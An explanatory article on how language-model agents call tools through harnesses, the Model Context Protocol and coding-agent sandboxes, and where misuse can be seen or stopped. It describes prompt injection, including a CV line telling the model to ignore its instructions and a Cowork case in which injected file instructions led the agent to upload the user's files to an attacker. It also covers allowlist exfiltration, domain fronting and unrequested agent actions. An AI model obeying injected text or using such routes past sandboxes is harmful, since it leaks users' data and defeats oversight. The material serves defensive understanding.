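# How language-model agents act through external tools, and where their misuse can be detected or blocked

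## How a model that only produces text can act on the world

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built around such models. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out some of what the model writes, such as a web search, a computer command or an email. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the process repeats until the task ends. Programmers use agents to write and test code, offices use them to search files and answer mail, and attackers use them too. Because the model writes the request and another program carries it out, whether anyone can notice or prevent a harmful action depends largely on how the two are connected.

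### What comes out of a model

A model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed calculation that uses them. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the calculation assigns a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A 500-token reply takes about 500 rounds.

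No step of the model's calculation opens a file or contacts another computer. The server that runs the model receives requests and sends replies over the internet, but a separate program handles that traffic and takes only text from the model. If the model writes out a web address, that does not contact the site. When OpenAI first connected its chatbot to outside services, its *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that language models on their own can only "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers, likewise states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

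A model can't reach the network on its own because its calculation only produces text. Nobody designed this gap as a safeguard. Engineers build a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and addresses a program can reach) to contain a program, and they can test whether it does. The gap between a model and the network is only a missing connection, which a developer can supply in a few lines of code. Even without that connection, the text can do harm, since a person can always read a command off the screen and type it in.

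### One request, followed through the loop

Engineers call the connecting software a harness, or scaffolding. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Suppose a user types, "When is the first train from Leeds to York tomorrow? Email the time to Sam." The harness has two tools, one that looks up trains and one that sends email.

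1. The harness sends the model the user's message together with a description of each tool: its name, a sentence on its purpose, and the arguments it expects. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, these descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the prompt. To the model, a tool is a short passage of text.
2. The model writes a tool call, something like `find_train(from: "Leeds", to: "York", when: "first tomorrow")`, and stops. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
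3. The harness reads the call, matches the name to a piece of code and runs that code with those arguments. This code opens the connection to the timetable service.
4. The answer comes back, say 05:50. The harness adds it to the conversation and sends everything to the model again: the user's message, the tool call and the result. The model carries nothing over from its previous run, so this transcript is all it has to go on.
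5. The model writes a second call, `send_email`, with Sam's address and a line about the 05:50. The harness sends the email and reports back "sent".
6. The model writes an ordinary reply to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Anthropic points out that the model receives a tool's description and its result but never its code. If `find_train` did something else and still returned a plausible time, the transcript would look the same. Likewise, the word "sent" is text supplied by the harness and doesn't prove that anything was sent. Whoever writes the harness therefore controls both what a tool call does and what the model learns about it afterwards.

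Providers (the companies that run models on their own computers and sell access) train their models to work this way. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude on thousands of successful runs using Anthropic's standard tool descriptions for tasks such as running commands and editing files, and that Claude uses those tools more reliably than equivalents that developers write themselves. Developers also train open-weight models this way, and anyone can download those models' parameters and run them without a provider seeing the use. In the format that OpenAI documents for its own open-weight models, a tool call is again text addressed to a named function, and whoever runs the model supplies the software that parses it.

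Researchers and companies built this loop in stages. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a Google model to alternate written reasoning with actions, and gave it an observation from outside after each action. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools in the middle of its sentences. Software paused generation at a special marker, made the call, inserted the result and let the model continue. This small model beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on three tests of factual recall, although nearly all the answers came from a question-answering tool that was itself a language model. Toolformer allowed at most one call per input, so it did not loop. OpenAI's plugins followed in March 2023, and in June OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models fine-tuned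 to recognise when a request needs a tool and to write the arguments in a fixed format. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog note on that release titled *OpenAI*, called it effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. Developers still had to write a separate connector for every service, and in November 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered an open standard (MCP) to replace those connectors.

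### Where a tool runs

A tool can run on the provider's computers, the user's machine or a third party's server, and where it runs determines who can observe its use. Anthropic runs its web search, page fetching and code execution tools on its own servers. One request from an application may trigger several searches before the application receives a response, and Anthropic limits how many rounds the model can go through before it pauses. The provider handles the call, the execution and the result for these tools, and can interrupt any of them.

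Commands, file edits and browser actions usually run on the user's own laptop or on the servers of the business that built the application. Anthropic publishes descriptions for such tools and leaves the execution to the customer. It also reports that the vast majority of tool use consists of tools that customers define and run themselves. In these cases, the provider can read the model's tool call and whatever the harness sends back, but it cannot observe what runs in between.

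Third parties became involved in 2023, when plugins let ChatGPT users switch on services from Expedia, OpenTable, Slack and others. Each call to a service went to that company's server. MCP has since generalized this arrangement. The third party receives little beyond the arguments of the calls sent to it. In the train example, a rail company would see a timetable query and a mail service would see a message to Sam, and neither would have reason to connect the two.

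### Narrow tools and general tools

How much the gap between model and network limits a model in practice depends on what the tools allow. *ReAct* gave the model a tool with three actions: fetch the opening sentences of a named Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given string, and finish with an answer. A model could do little harm with these, but the tool still changed how it failed. In a sample of wrong answers to multi-step questions, Yao and colleagues found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without the tool, and none when it had the tool. The overall score on those questions did not improve (27.4% correct with the tool, 29.4% without), partly because empty or useless search results caused 23% of the failures with the tool. On a fact-checking test, the tool raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%.

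With a narrow tool, such as a timetable lookup, the harness's code fixes in advance what can happen, and the model only fills in a station and a date. A general tool runs any command, so the model's text is itself the program. The model can write a command that fetches the timetable, or one that deletes the user's files or copies them to a stranger's server, and a harness that executes whatever it receives will run any of these. The model still only produces text, but if the machine has an open internet connection, very little practical separation remains between producing text and acting on the world.

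The first two tools OpenAI built itself, both from March 2023, each gave the model one kind of freedom and restricted another. The browser could reach the open web but could only send requests that fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. For example, a request for a page can still send information out in the text of the web address. The code interpreter could run any Python program the model wrote, so OpenAI put it in a sandbox with no internet access, accepting that this made it less useful.

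Users have since pushed towards general tools with wide access, because such tools get more done. In an engineering post, Anthropic writes that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing with access. The company concludes that engineers have to limit that damage by controlling the agent's environment. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, but it is plausible that each new permission makes an agent more useful while increasing the damage it could do if it misbehaves.

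### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

Harm through an agent can come from three sources, which differ in who, if anyone, wants it.

Misuse is harm that the person directing the agent intends. A fraudster might tell the train-and-email agent to write to ten thousand pensioners, posing as their bank. Before the plugin launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails.

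Hijacking is harm that results when a third party's text or tool redirects someone else's agent. Its main form is prompt injection. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him. This can work because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one stream of tokens. Databases had a similar weakness until programmers began marking off data so that the database engine could never treat it as a command. A model predicts the next token without enforcing any such division, and David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. Malicious tool descriptions can also steer a model, because it takes them in as trusted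 context, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent.

Overreach is when an agent takes a harmful action that neither the user nor a third party asked for. For example, the agent looks up the train to York, finds that the operator has cancelled it, and books a £90 taxi on the user's card.

The companies divide the risk in much the same way. OpenAI's plugin announcement covered bad actors, prompt injection, and mistaken or misaligned actions by the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the categories of user misuse, model misbehaviour, and attacks that arrive through files, tools or network content. An investigator usually needs the surrounding conversation to tell which of these is behind a tool call, because a call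 that sends an email looks the same whether a fraudster ordered it, a hidden instruction prompted it or the model produced it unasked.

### Six checkpoints between the model and its target

Someone can see or stop an action at up to six points between the model and whatever it acts on.

| Checkpoint | Who normally runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The developer, who trains it into the model | Decline to write the tool call |
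| The provider's monitoring | The provider | Read prompts, tool calls and returned results; block replies; close accounts |
| The harness | The user, or the company whose application the user runs | Reject a call, ask a person to confirm it, keep a log |
| The gateway or tool server | The user's employer, or the third party that offers the tool | Check, log or refuse a call |
| The network filter | Whoever operates the sandbox or the local network | Refuse a connection to a given address |
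| The target | The owner of the website, mail server or database | Demand a password, limit traffic, block the sender |

Few agents pass through all six. A hobbyist's script on a laptop may have no gateway or filter. When a tool runs on the provider's computers, the provider operates most of the path.

Much of the advice to developers concerns the middle of the table. In June 2023 OpenAI recommended that an application ask the user before it sends an email, posts online or makes a purchase. David C puts more weight on fixed rules in ordinary code, which limit what the system can do regardless of what the model writes. One such rule, which he credits to an exchange between two developers, is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has, so an agent should lose access to sensitive tools while it works through emails from strangers. He also wants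 developers to log tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the failed ones give early warning. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly argues that good training is not enough, since an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

All of this advice depends on the person running the harness wanting it to be safe. That is true in hijacking and usually in overreach, where the user is a victim and has good reason to install a confirmation step or a filter. In misuse, the attacker runs the harness, so he can delete the confirmation step, leave the log switched off and open the network filter on his own machine. He also doesn't have to help the target recognise his harness. OpenAI's 2023 browser helped site owners recognise it by identifying itself by name to every website, obeying the files that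 site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, and using network addresses that OpenAI had published. The attacker still has to get past the model's refusals, the provider's monitoring, any outside tool server he relies on, and the target's defences. If he runs an open-weight model on his own hardware, he also avoids the provider's monitoring and can try to train the refusals away.

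## The Model Context Protocol: one tool call followed from model to network

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's open standard for the format of messages between a harness and the programs that carry out its tool calls. The current version dates from 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page divides the software into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, exchanges text with the model and controls which connections exist. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with its own server. Servers offer the tools and can run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere.

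Suppose a woman in York pastes her home insurance policy into a chat application and asks whether it covers the flooding that is forecast for this week. The application runs on her laptop and uses a provider's model. A search company runs a remote MCP server with one tool, called `search`.

### Discovery, the call and the user's consent

Before the model can search, the client has to find out what the server offers. It sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a description of each tool, with a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return different lists to callers with different permissions. So far the search company can see the request for the list, the network address it came from, and the account used if the server requires a login, but it has received nothing about the insurance policy.

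The host adds the tool descriptions to the model's context, next to the woman's question and her policy. The model then writes a tool call with the query "flood warnings York". The provider can read all of this, but the search company has not received any of it yet.

The host can now stop the call or ask the user about it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show which tools the model has, indicate when one runs, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and show the arguments before the client sends them. The model chooses those arguments, and it could have put her policy number into the query. A confirmation screen would be her only chance to notice before the number reached the search company.

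These are only recommendations. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks advice that a developer may depart from for good reason. The consent rule states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. The overview page of the Model Context Protocol, in the draft of this revision, gives such words formal force only in capitals, so its lower-case statement that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" has no formal force. A host that runs every call without asking therefore breaks no formal requirement.

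### The message from client to server

If the host allows the call, the client sends it as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends when someone submits a web form. The request below is adapted from the worked example in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). The lines before the blank line are headers, and the rest is the body.

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: search.example.com
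Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search",
    "arguments": { "query": "flood warnings York" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "YorkChat", "version": "2.4"
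      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

| Part of the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp`, `Host` | Send this data to the server's one address for MCP messages |
| `Content-Type` | The body is JSON, a common text format for structured data |
| `Accept` | The client can take the reply as a single JSON object or as a stream of updates |
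| `Authorization` | A token showing that the user has granted access; absent if the server needs no login |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the operation and the tool name from the body |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The revision in use, which must match `protocolVersion` in the body |
| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a named operation |
| `id` | A label that the server repeats in its reply, so that the client can pair the two |
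| `method` | The operation: here, run a tool |
| `name`, `arguments` | The tool and the input that the model wrote for it |
| `clientInfo` | The client's name and version, which the client may omit |
| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features that the client supports; here, none |

The search company now has the query, the token and the network address the request came from. It doesn't have the woman's question, her policy or any calls to other servers. One of MCP's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, and the message format supports this because the body carries only the arguments of one call. The principle still depends on the host and the model. For example, a server could offer a tool whose schema includes a field for "all relevant background", and the model might put the policy in it.

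The company also can't be sure which application sent the request. A client gives its name in the `clientInfo` field, but anyone can write a client that gives the name of a well-known product. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this field, and advises against relying on it for security decisions.

### The server's own connection, and the result

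To answer the query, the search server may look in its own index or fetch a page from the flood agency's website. MCP covers only the messages between client and server, so whoever wrote the server decides how it connects to the website. If the server fetches the page, the agency's logs will show the search company's network address, not the woman's. They won't show her token either, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids servers to pass on tokens they receive from clients. To find out who was behind the visit, the agency would have to ask the search company.

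The server then replies to the client:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Two flood warnings are in force near York." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `id` pairs this reply with the request. The `content` field holds the text for the model, and `isError` would be true if the search had failed in a way the model might correct, such as a badly formatted date. The specification recommends that clients check results before passing them on. Once the host adds the text to the model's context, the provider has the conversation, the call and the result, but no record of which sites the server contacted.

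A `resultType` of `input_required` means that the server needs more input, such as a confirmation, before it can finish. The client collects the answer and resends the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), wants to use this to ask users for confirmation before a query deletes data. The mechanism lets a tool's owner ask for consent even if the host's developer never thought to. But the client supplies the answer, so anyone who writes their own client can make it always answer yes.

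### A server on the user's own machine

The search server could also be a program on the woman's laptop. The host would start it and exchange the same JSON messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. These messages would have no HTTP headers and would not leave the laptop, so a gateway elsewhere on the network could not inspect them.

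Remote and local servers also carry different risks. A remote server can reach whatever its operator has connected it to and whatever the user's token gives it access to. A local server normally runs with the permissions of the user's account, so unless something restricts it, it can read her documents as well as search the web. It takes its credentials from the environment, the settings the operating system gives a program when it starts. When it contacts the flood agency, the agency sees her own network address, and the request looks much like one from her browser.

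Installing a local server therefore means running a stranger's program. An enhancement proposal for the Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the full, exact command and wait for the user's approval. The software company Red Hat advises running local servers in a sandbox. Some local servers use HTTP instead of standard input and output. A web page open in the user's browser may be able to send requests to these servers through a technique called DNS rebinding, so the specification requires HTTP servers to check which site a request came from.

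### Tool names that a gateway can read

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. Before that, a gateway had to decrypt each message and parse the whole JSON body to find out which tool it called. The proposal that introduced the headers gives this as the reason rate limiters, firewalls and monitoring tools could do little with MCP traffic. An employer's gateway can now permit `search` and refuse `send_email` after reading one header line. The gateway must still decrypt the traffic, because HTTPS encrypts headers along with the body.

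Because the header copies a value from the body, a dishonest client could put `search` in the header and `delete_files` in the body. The revision therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject the request if they differ. Older versions don't require this check, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that a gateway enforcing policy on copied headers refuse requests that declare an older version or none. An employer who follows this advice loses access to tools whose developers haven't yet upgraded. The check also depends on an honest server, so someone who controls both the client and the server can skip it.

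Headers also give a gateway much less information than the full request. In the specification's database example, the developer marks the tool's `region` argument for copying, so the client adds a header with the value `us-west1`. The query itself, which asks for every record in a table of users, stays in the body. In a post on the new revision, the Agentic AI Foundation calls these custom headers the underrated part of the change. They allow finer rules, but the server's developer chooses which arguments to expose, and the specification advises against exposing passwords or personal data because every intermediary can read the headers. A gateway still has to read the body to judge what a general tool is about to do.

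### Linking calls after the end of sessions

Before this revision, a client opened its connection with a short exchange called a handshake. The server could then assign a session ID, which the client had to attach to every later request. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so a company can spread requests across many machines that don't share a record of sessions.

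Losing the session ID could make oversight harder. Someone might run forty searches in an hour that are each harmless alone but together build a list of one company's staff, with their roles and home towns. Previously, if the server had assigned a session ID, all forty requests carried it, and anyone who could read the headers could group them. Under the new revision, the server's operator has to link them some other way.

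The access token is the best substitute because it ties requests to an account, so an operator whose server requires login loses little. A server open to everyone has no tokens, which leaves network addresses and client names as weaker substitutes. Network addresses help if the client runs on a laptop, but a hosted chat service may send thousands of users' requests from the same few addresses. The client's name is optional, unverified and identical for everyone who uses the same application.

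In some cases, two other identifiers can do more than a session ID did. A tool that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now returns a handle like `basket_id`, which the model repeats as an argument in later calls. The operator can follow that handle, but a plain search tool has no reason to issue one. The protocol has also standardized field names for trace context, an identifier that software passes along so that engineers can reconstruct a chain of requests. According to the release-candidate announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can begin in the host and continue through the client and the server to whatever the server contacts. A session ID covered only one client and one server. But the trace fields are optional and the client fills them in, so someone who wants to avoid attention can omit them or change them with every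 call.

One of the maintainers' own changes suggests that the loss is real. They removed `tasks/list`, an operation for listing long-running jobs, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to the right caller. However, Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer quoted in the release announcement, says the new design makes it easier to add analytics to his customers' servers. Those analytics show customers how people use their tools, which is a different task from tracking a user who is hiding.

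Linking calls to anonymous servers has become somewhat harder, at least for ordinary users who do nothing to avoid being linked. The change matters less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker could always start a new session. Session IDs also never linked calls across different servers. The host's log can link those calls, and so can the provider's records when the model runs on a provider's computers.

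### Stricter authorization, where a server uses it

MCP bases its login rules on OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let a person sign in to one service with an account from another. An authorization server, which may or may not belong to the same company as the MCP server, interacts with the user and issues a token. The client then uses the token on the user's behalf (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, so a token for a user's calendar should not open her company's database.

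The July revision tightens several steps in this process. A host may hold logins for a dozen services, and an attacker who runs one of those services could try to make the client send him a login code that belongs to another. When a reply from an authorization server names its issuer, the client must now check that name before it exchanges the code for a token. Clients must also store their credentials for each authorization server separately and never use them with another. The maintainers have begun to phase out a procedure by which a client registers itself with each authorization server, in favor of a published document that describes the client.

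Tabata (2026), writing for the same foundation in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this takes so many rules because a typical deployment involves far more than a user and an application, and its trust relationships can cross several organisations. For example, MCP's security guide warns about a server that acts as a go-between for another company's service and uses one fixed identity for all its clients. If the user's browser still holds a record of her earlier consent, a malicious client may be able to obtain an authorization code without her being asked again.

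All of this applies only to servers that use authorization. The protocol's November 2025 revision made authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the May 2026 draft kept that wording. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should not use the scheme. Authorization establishes who may call a tool but not whether the purpose is acceptable, so a fraudster who opens his own account still gets a valid token.

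### What the protocol leaves to the host

MCP's overview page sets out principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, but states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This sentence appears in both the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) and the draft of the 2026 revision.

The York message has fields for the tool, the arguments and the protocol version, but none that records whether a person approved the call. Even if the designers added one, the client would fill it in, and the server would have no way to check it. A server that receives a `search` call with a valid token can't tell whether the user read the query and clicked "allow" or the host showed no approval prompt at all.

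The host's developer therefore has to build the consent screens, explain the risks, limit what each tool can reach and keep the logs. Servers must, among other things, validate inputs, control access and limit how often a caller can use a tool, but these requirements bind only developers who choose to comply. MCP makes it easier for a careful company to add checks, because every tool call has the same format and a gateway can read the tool's name. An attacker who writes his own host and servers can use the same format and leave out the checks. A malicious server can also follow the message format while returning text meant to hijack the model.

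### How much MCP is in use, and for what

In July 2026 the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. The number of users must be far smaller, because automated systems download the same library again each time they rebuild a program. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, gives a figure closer to actual use in the release announcement. He says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on Honeycomb's service each month.

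The best evidence on what the tools do comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model by editing a file, sending an email or clicking a button. Fourteen human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

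"Usage" means downloads of server packages, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it. He also counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, so each download of a popular browser server with twenty action tools adds twenty uses. Remote servers need no download, so the data mostly miss them. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so the 65% reflects the popularity of a smaller number of servers. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact share. The same rise appears among servers from registered companies, where action tools went from 21% to 71% of downloads.

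Much of the growth came from general tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Servers with such tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved the ability to act. Stein points out that these tools are harder to govern than narrow ones. They also make the new headers less useful to a gateway that reads tool names. A header that names `search` gives the operator a fair idea of what will follow, but one that names a mouse click could belong to a hotel booking or a bank transfer.

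## Coding agents behind a network filter

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write and repair software by running commands in a developer's project. Their main tool, the command line, is so general that its name doesn't indicate what a given call will do. Both companies therefore offer a sandbox that limits which files and processes a command can access while it runs, and a network filter that limits its outgoing connections.

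### What each product restricts by default

Each product has a local version, which runs commands on the developer's machine, and a cloud version, which runs them on the provider's computers. The table shows the default settings, according to the companies' documentation from May 2026 (Codex), July 2026 (Claude Code in the cloud) and October 2026 (local Claude Code).

| Product | Sandbox | Where commands can write | Internet access for commands |
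|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Off until the user turns it on | With the sandbox on: the project folder and a temporary folder | With the sandbox on: no address until the user or a classifier approves it |
| Codex, local | On | The project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Claude Code, cloud | A fresh virtual machine for each session | The virtual machine, which holds a copy of the project | A preset list of sites |
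| Codex, cloud | A container that OpenAI runs | The container | On during setup, off once the agent starts |

By default, the operating system enforces limits on what Codex can do, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code lacks these limits by default because Anthropic leaves its local sandbox off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans now start in a mode where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Unless they also turn on the sandbox, their protection depends on a model's judgement of each action.

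Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox doesn't work on Windows unless the user installs a Linux layer. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default.

In Codex's cloud version, a setup script with full internet access downloads whatever the project needs. The agent then runs without internet access by default, though users can turn it on. On a laptop, turning on network access in Codex lets commands reach the whole internet unless the user also turns on a separate filter.

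### How the operating system forces traffic through the filter

When Claude Code's sandbox is on and the model writes a command, the harness has the operating system start it with reduced permissions. Every process that the command starts inherits the same limits. If one of them tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the write, regardless of its purpose.

The sandbox handles network access differently, because most development work needs some. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the outside. On a Mac, the operating system blocks nearly all outgoing connections. Either way, the command can still reach a proxy, a program that relays traffic, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. This proxy is the network filter: it compares the requested site's name with its lists and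 then connects, refuses or waits for a decision. Programs that don't support proxies, including most database software, can't connect at all.

OpenAI's work on Windows shows why the operating system has to block the other routes. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version of the sandbox that needed no administrator rights. It changed the proxy settings to point to a dead address. Git and many package installers read those settings and failed to connect, as intended. But any program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory".

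Windows Firewall could block such connections, but its rules apply to a user account or a program. Blocking Python or the developer's account would have cut off network access for all her Python programs or for everything she ran. OpenAI therefore created a separate Windows account for offline commands and blocked that account's outgoing traffic. Setup now requires administrator rights, but a command can no longer reach the network by ignoring a setting.

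### Installing a package and sending a file

In this example, the developer's allowlist contains only `registry.npmjs.org`, which distributes JavaScript packages. She has also chosen the strict setting, under which the filter blocks every other address without prompting her.

1. She asks the agent to display dates in a different format. The model writes `npm install example-dates` to fetch a package for this.
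2. The installer asks the filter for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`. The name is on the list, so the filter connects it.
3. The installer saves the package in the project folder, where the sandbox allows writing.
4. Unknown to the developer, someone has tampered with the package and added a script that runs during installation. The script reads a customer list from another folder and asks the filter for a connection to `files.example.net`. That name isn't on the list, so the filter refuses.
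5. The script tries to connect without the filter. It has no route to the network, so this fails too.

The script could run without the developer or the model noticing it. An approval prompt would have shown the developer an ordinary installation command, and she would probably have accepted it.

Without the strict setting, the filter might prompt her about the new address or leave the decision to a classifier, depending on her permission mode. The model can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, because many tools don't work inside it. A user or a classifier normally has to approve this, and an administrator can forbid it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command past the sandbox this way.

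### Why file and network limits need each other

The script could read the customer list because Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files that contain passwords and keys. Only the network filter kept the list on the laptop. Codex also lets commands read almost anywhere by default.

The filter also depends on the file limits. Claude Code reads its permissions from settings files, some of them inside the project folder. A command that could edit these files could grant itself more access, or add a program that Claude Code would later start outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore stops commands from changing them, even those in the project folder, where commands can write other files. If the user turns off the file limits but keeps the filter, a command can make such a change and use it on the next run.

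Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of weaknesses in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project included a settings file containing a command. Claude Code ran the command at startup, before asking whether she trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes such files.

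### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Files that hold passwords or access tokens are too valuable to leave in the sandbox. A thief who steals one of these credentials can act as the user from anywhere, long after the agent has stopped. If the credential never enters the sandbox, a hijacked agent, a careless user or a malicious package can't leak it from there.

The agent still needs some way to log in. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, on its own servers. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that the virtual machine holds only a limited credential, which a proxy outside the machine checks and swaps for the real one. Locally, users can set up a similar protection called masking, which gives commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. The filter inserts the real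 credential only in requests to sites the user has chosen. OpenAI's simpler approach in its cloud is to delete configured secrets before the agent starts.

A proxy that adds credentials prevents their theft, but a hijacked agent could still use the proxy during the session to change code under the developer's name. Anthropic therefore restricts uploads through its GitHub proxy to the session's current branch, the copy of the code the agent is working on. Credentials for other services have less protection, because Anthropic's cloud version has no dedicated store for them and any command can read one that a user puts in the environment's settings.

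### Permitted sites that accept uploads

An allowlist can let stolen data out through an approved address. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine behind a network filter. The filter had to permit `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's service. An attacker could place a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies a customer's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

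Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function the site offers, including any that accepts files. Anthropic fixed this case by adding a check inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The check had to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

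Most entries on a developer's allowlist have no such check. Claude Code's preset cloud list includes GitHub and every address under `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional list of similar breadth for Codex. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that the methods researchers have demonstrated for extracting data through that list still work. Even the single site in the package example accepts new packages from anyone with an account.

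OpenAI lets users limit Codex's network access to the types of request that normally fetch data. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a bug report contains a command that sends the project's latest change to an outside website, and Codex runs it. The restriction would block this upload even if the website were on the allowed list. Data could still leak through the web addresses Codex requests, as with OpenAI's 2023 browser.

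A filter has to read the request as well as the site's name to enforce this kind of rule. Claude Code's local filter normally doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the site name the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might name a permitted site and reach a different one through the same hosting service, a technique called domain fronting. A company can substitute its own filter that decrypts and inspects all the agent's traffic, but this takes more work and exposes that traffic to the filter.

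Some tools also bypass the allowlist. MCP connectors in Claude Code's cloud version send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so an agent with its internet access set to "None" could still send email if the user left a mail connector enabled.

### Filters compared with asking the user

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to prompt the user for approval to write, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and believes they paid less attention to each one as the number grew, which engineers call approval fatigue. The number of prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced the sandbox, which lets commands run without a prompt inside its limits.

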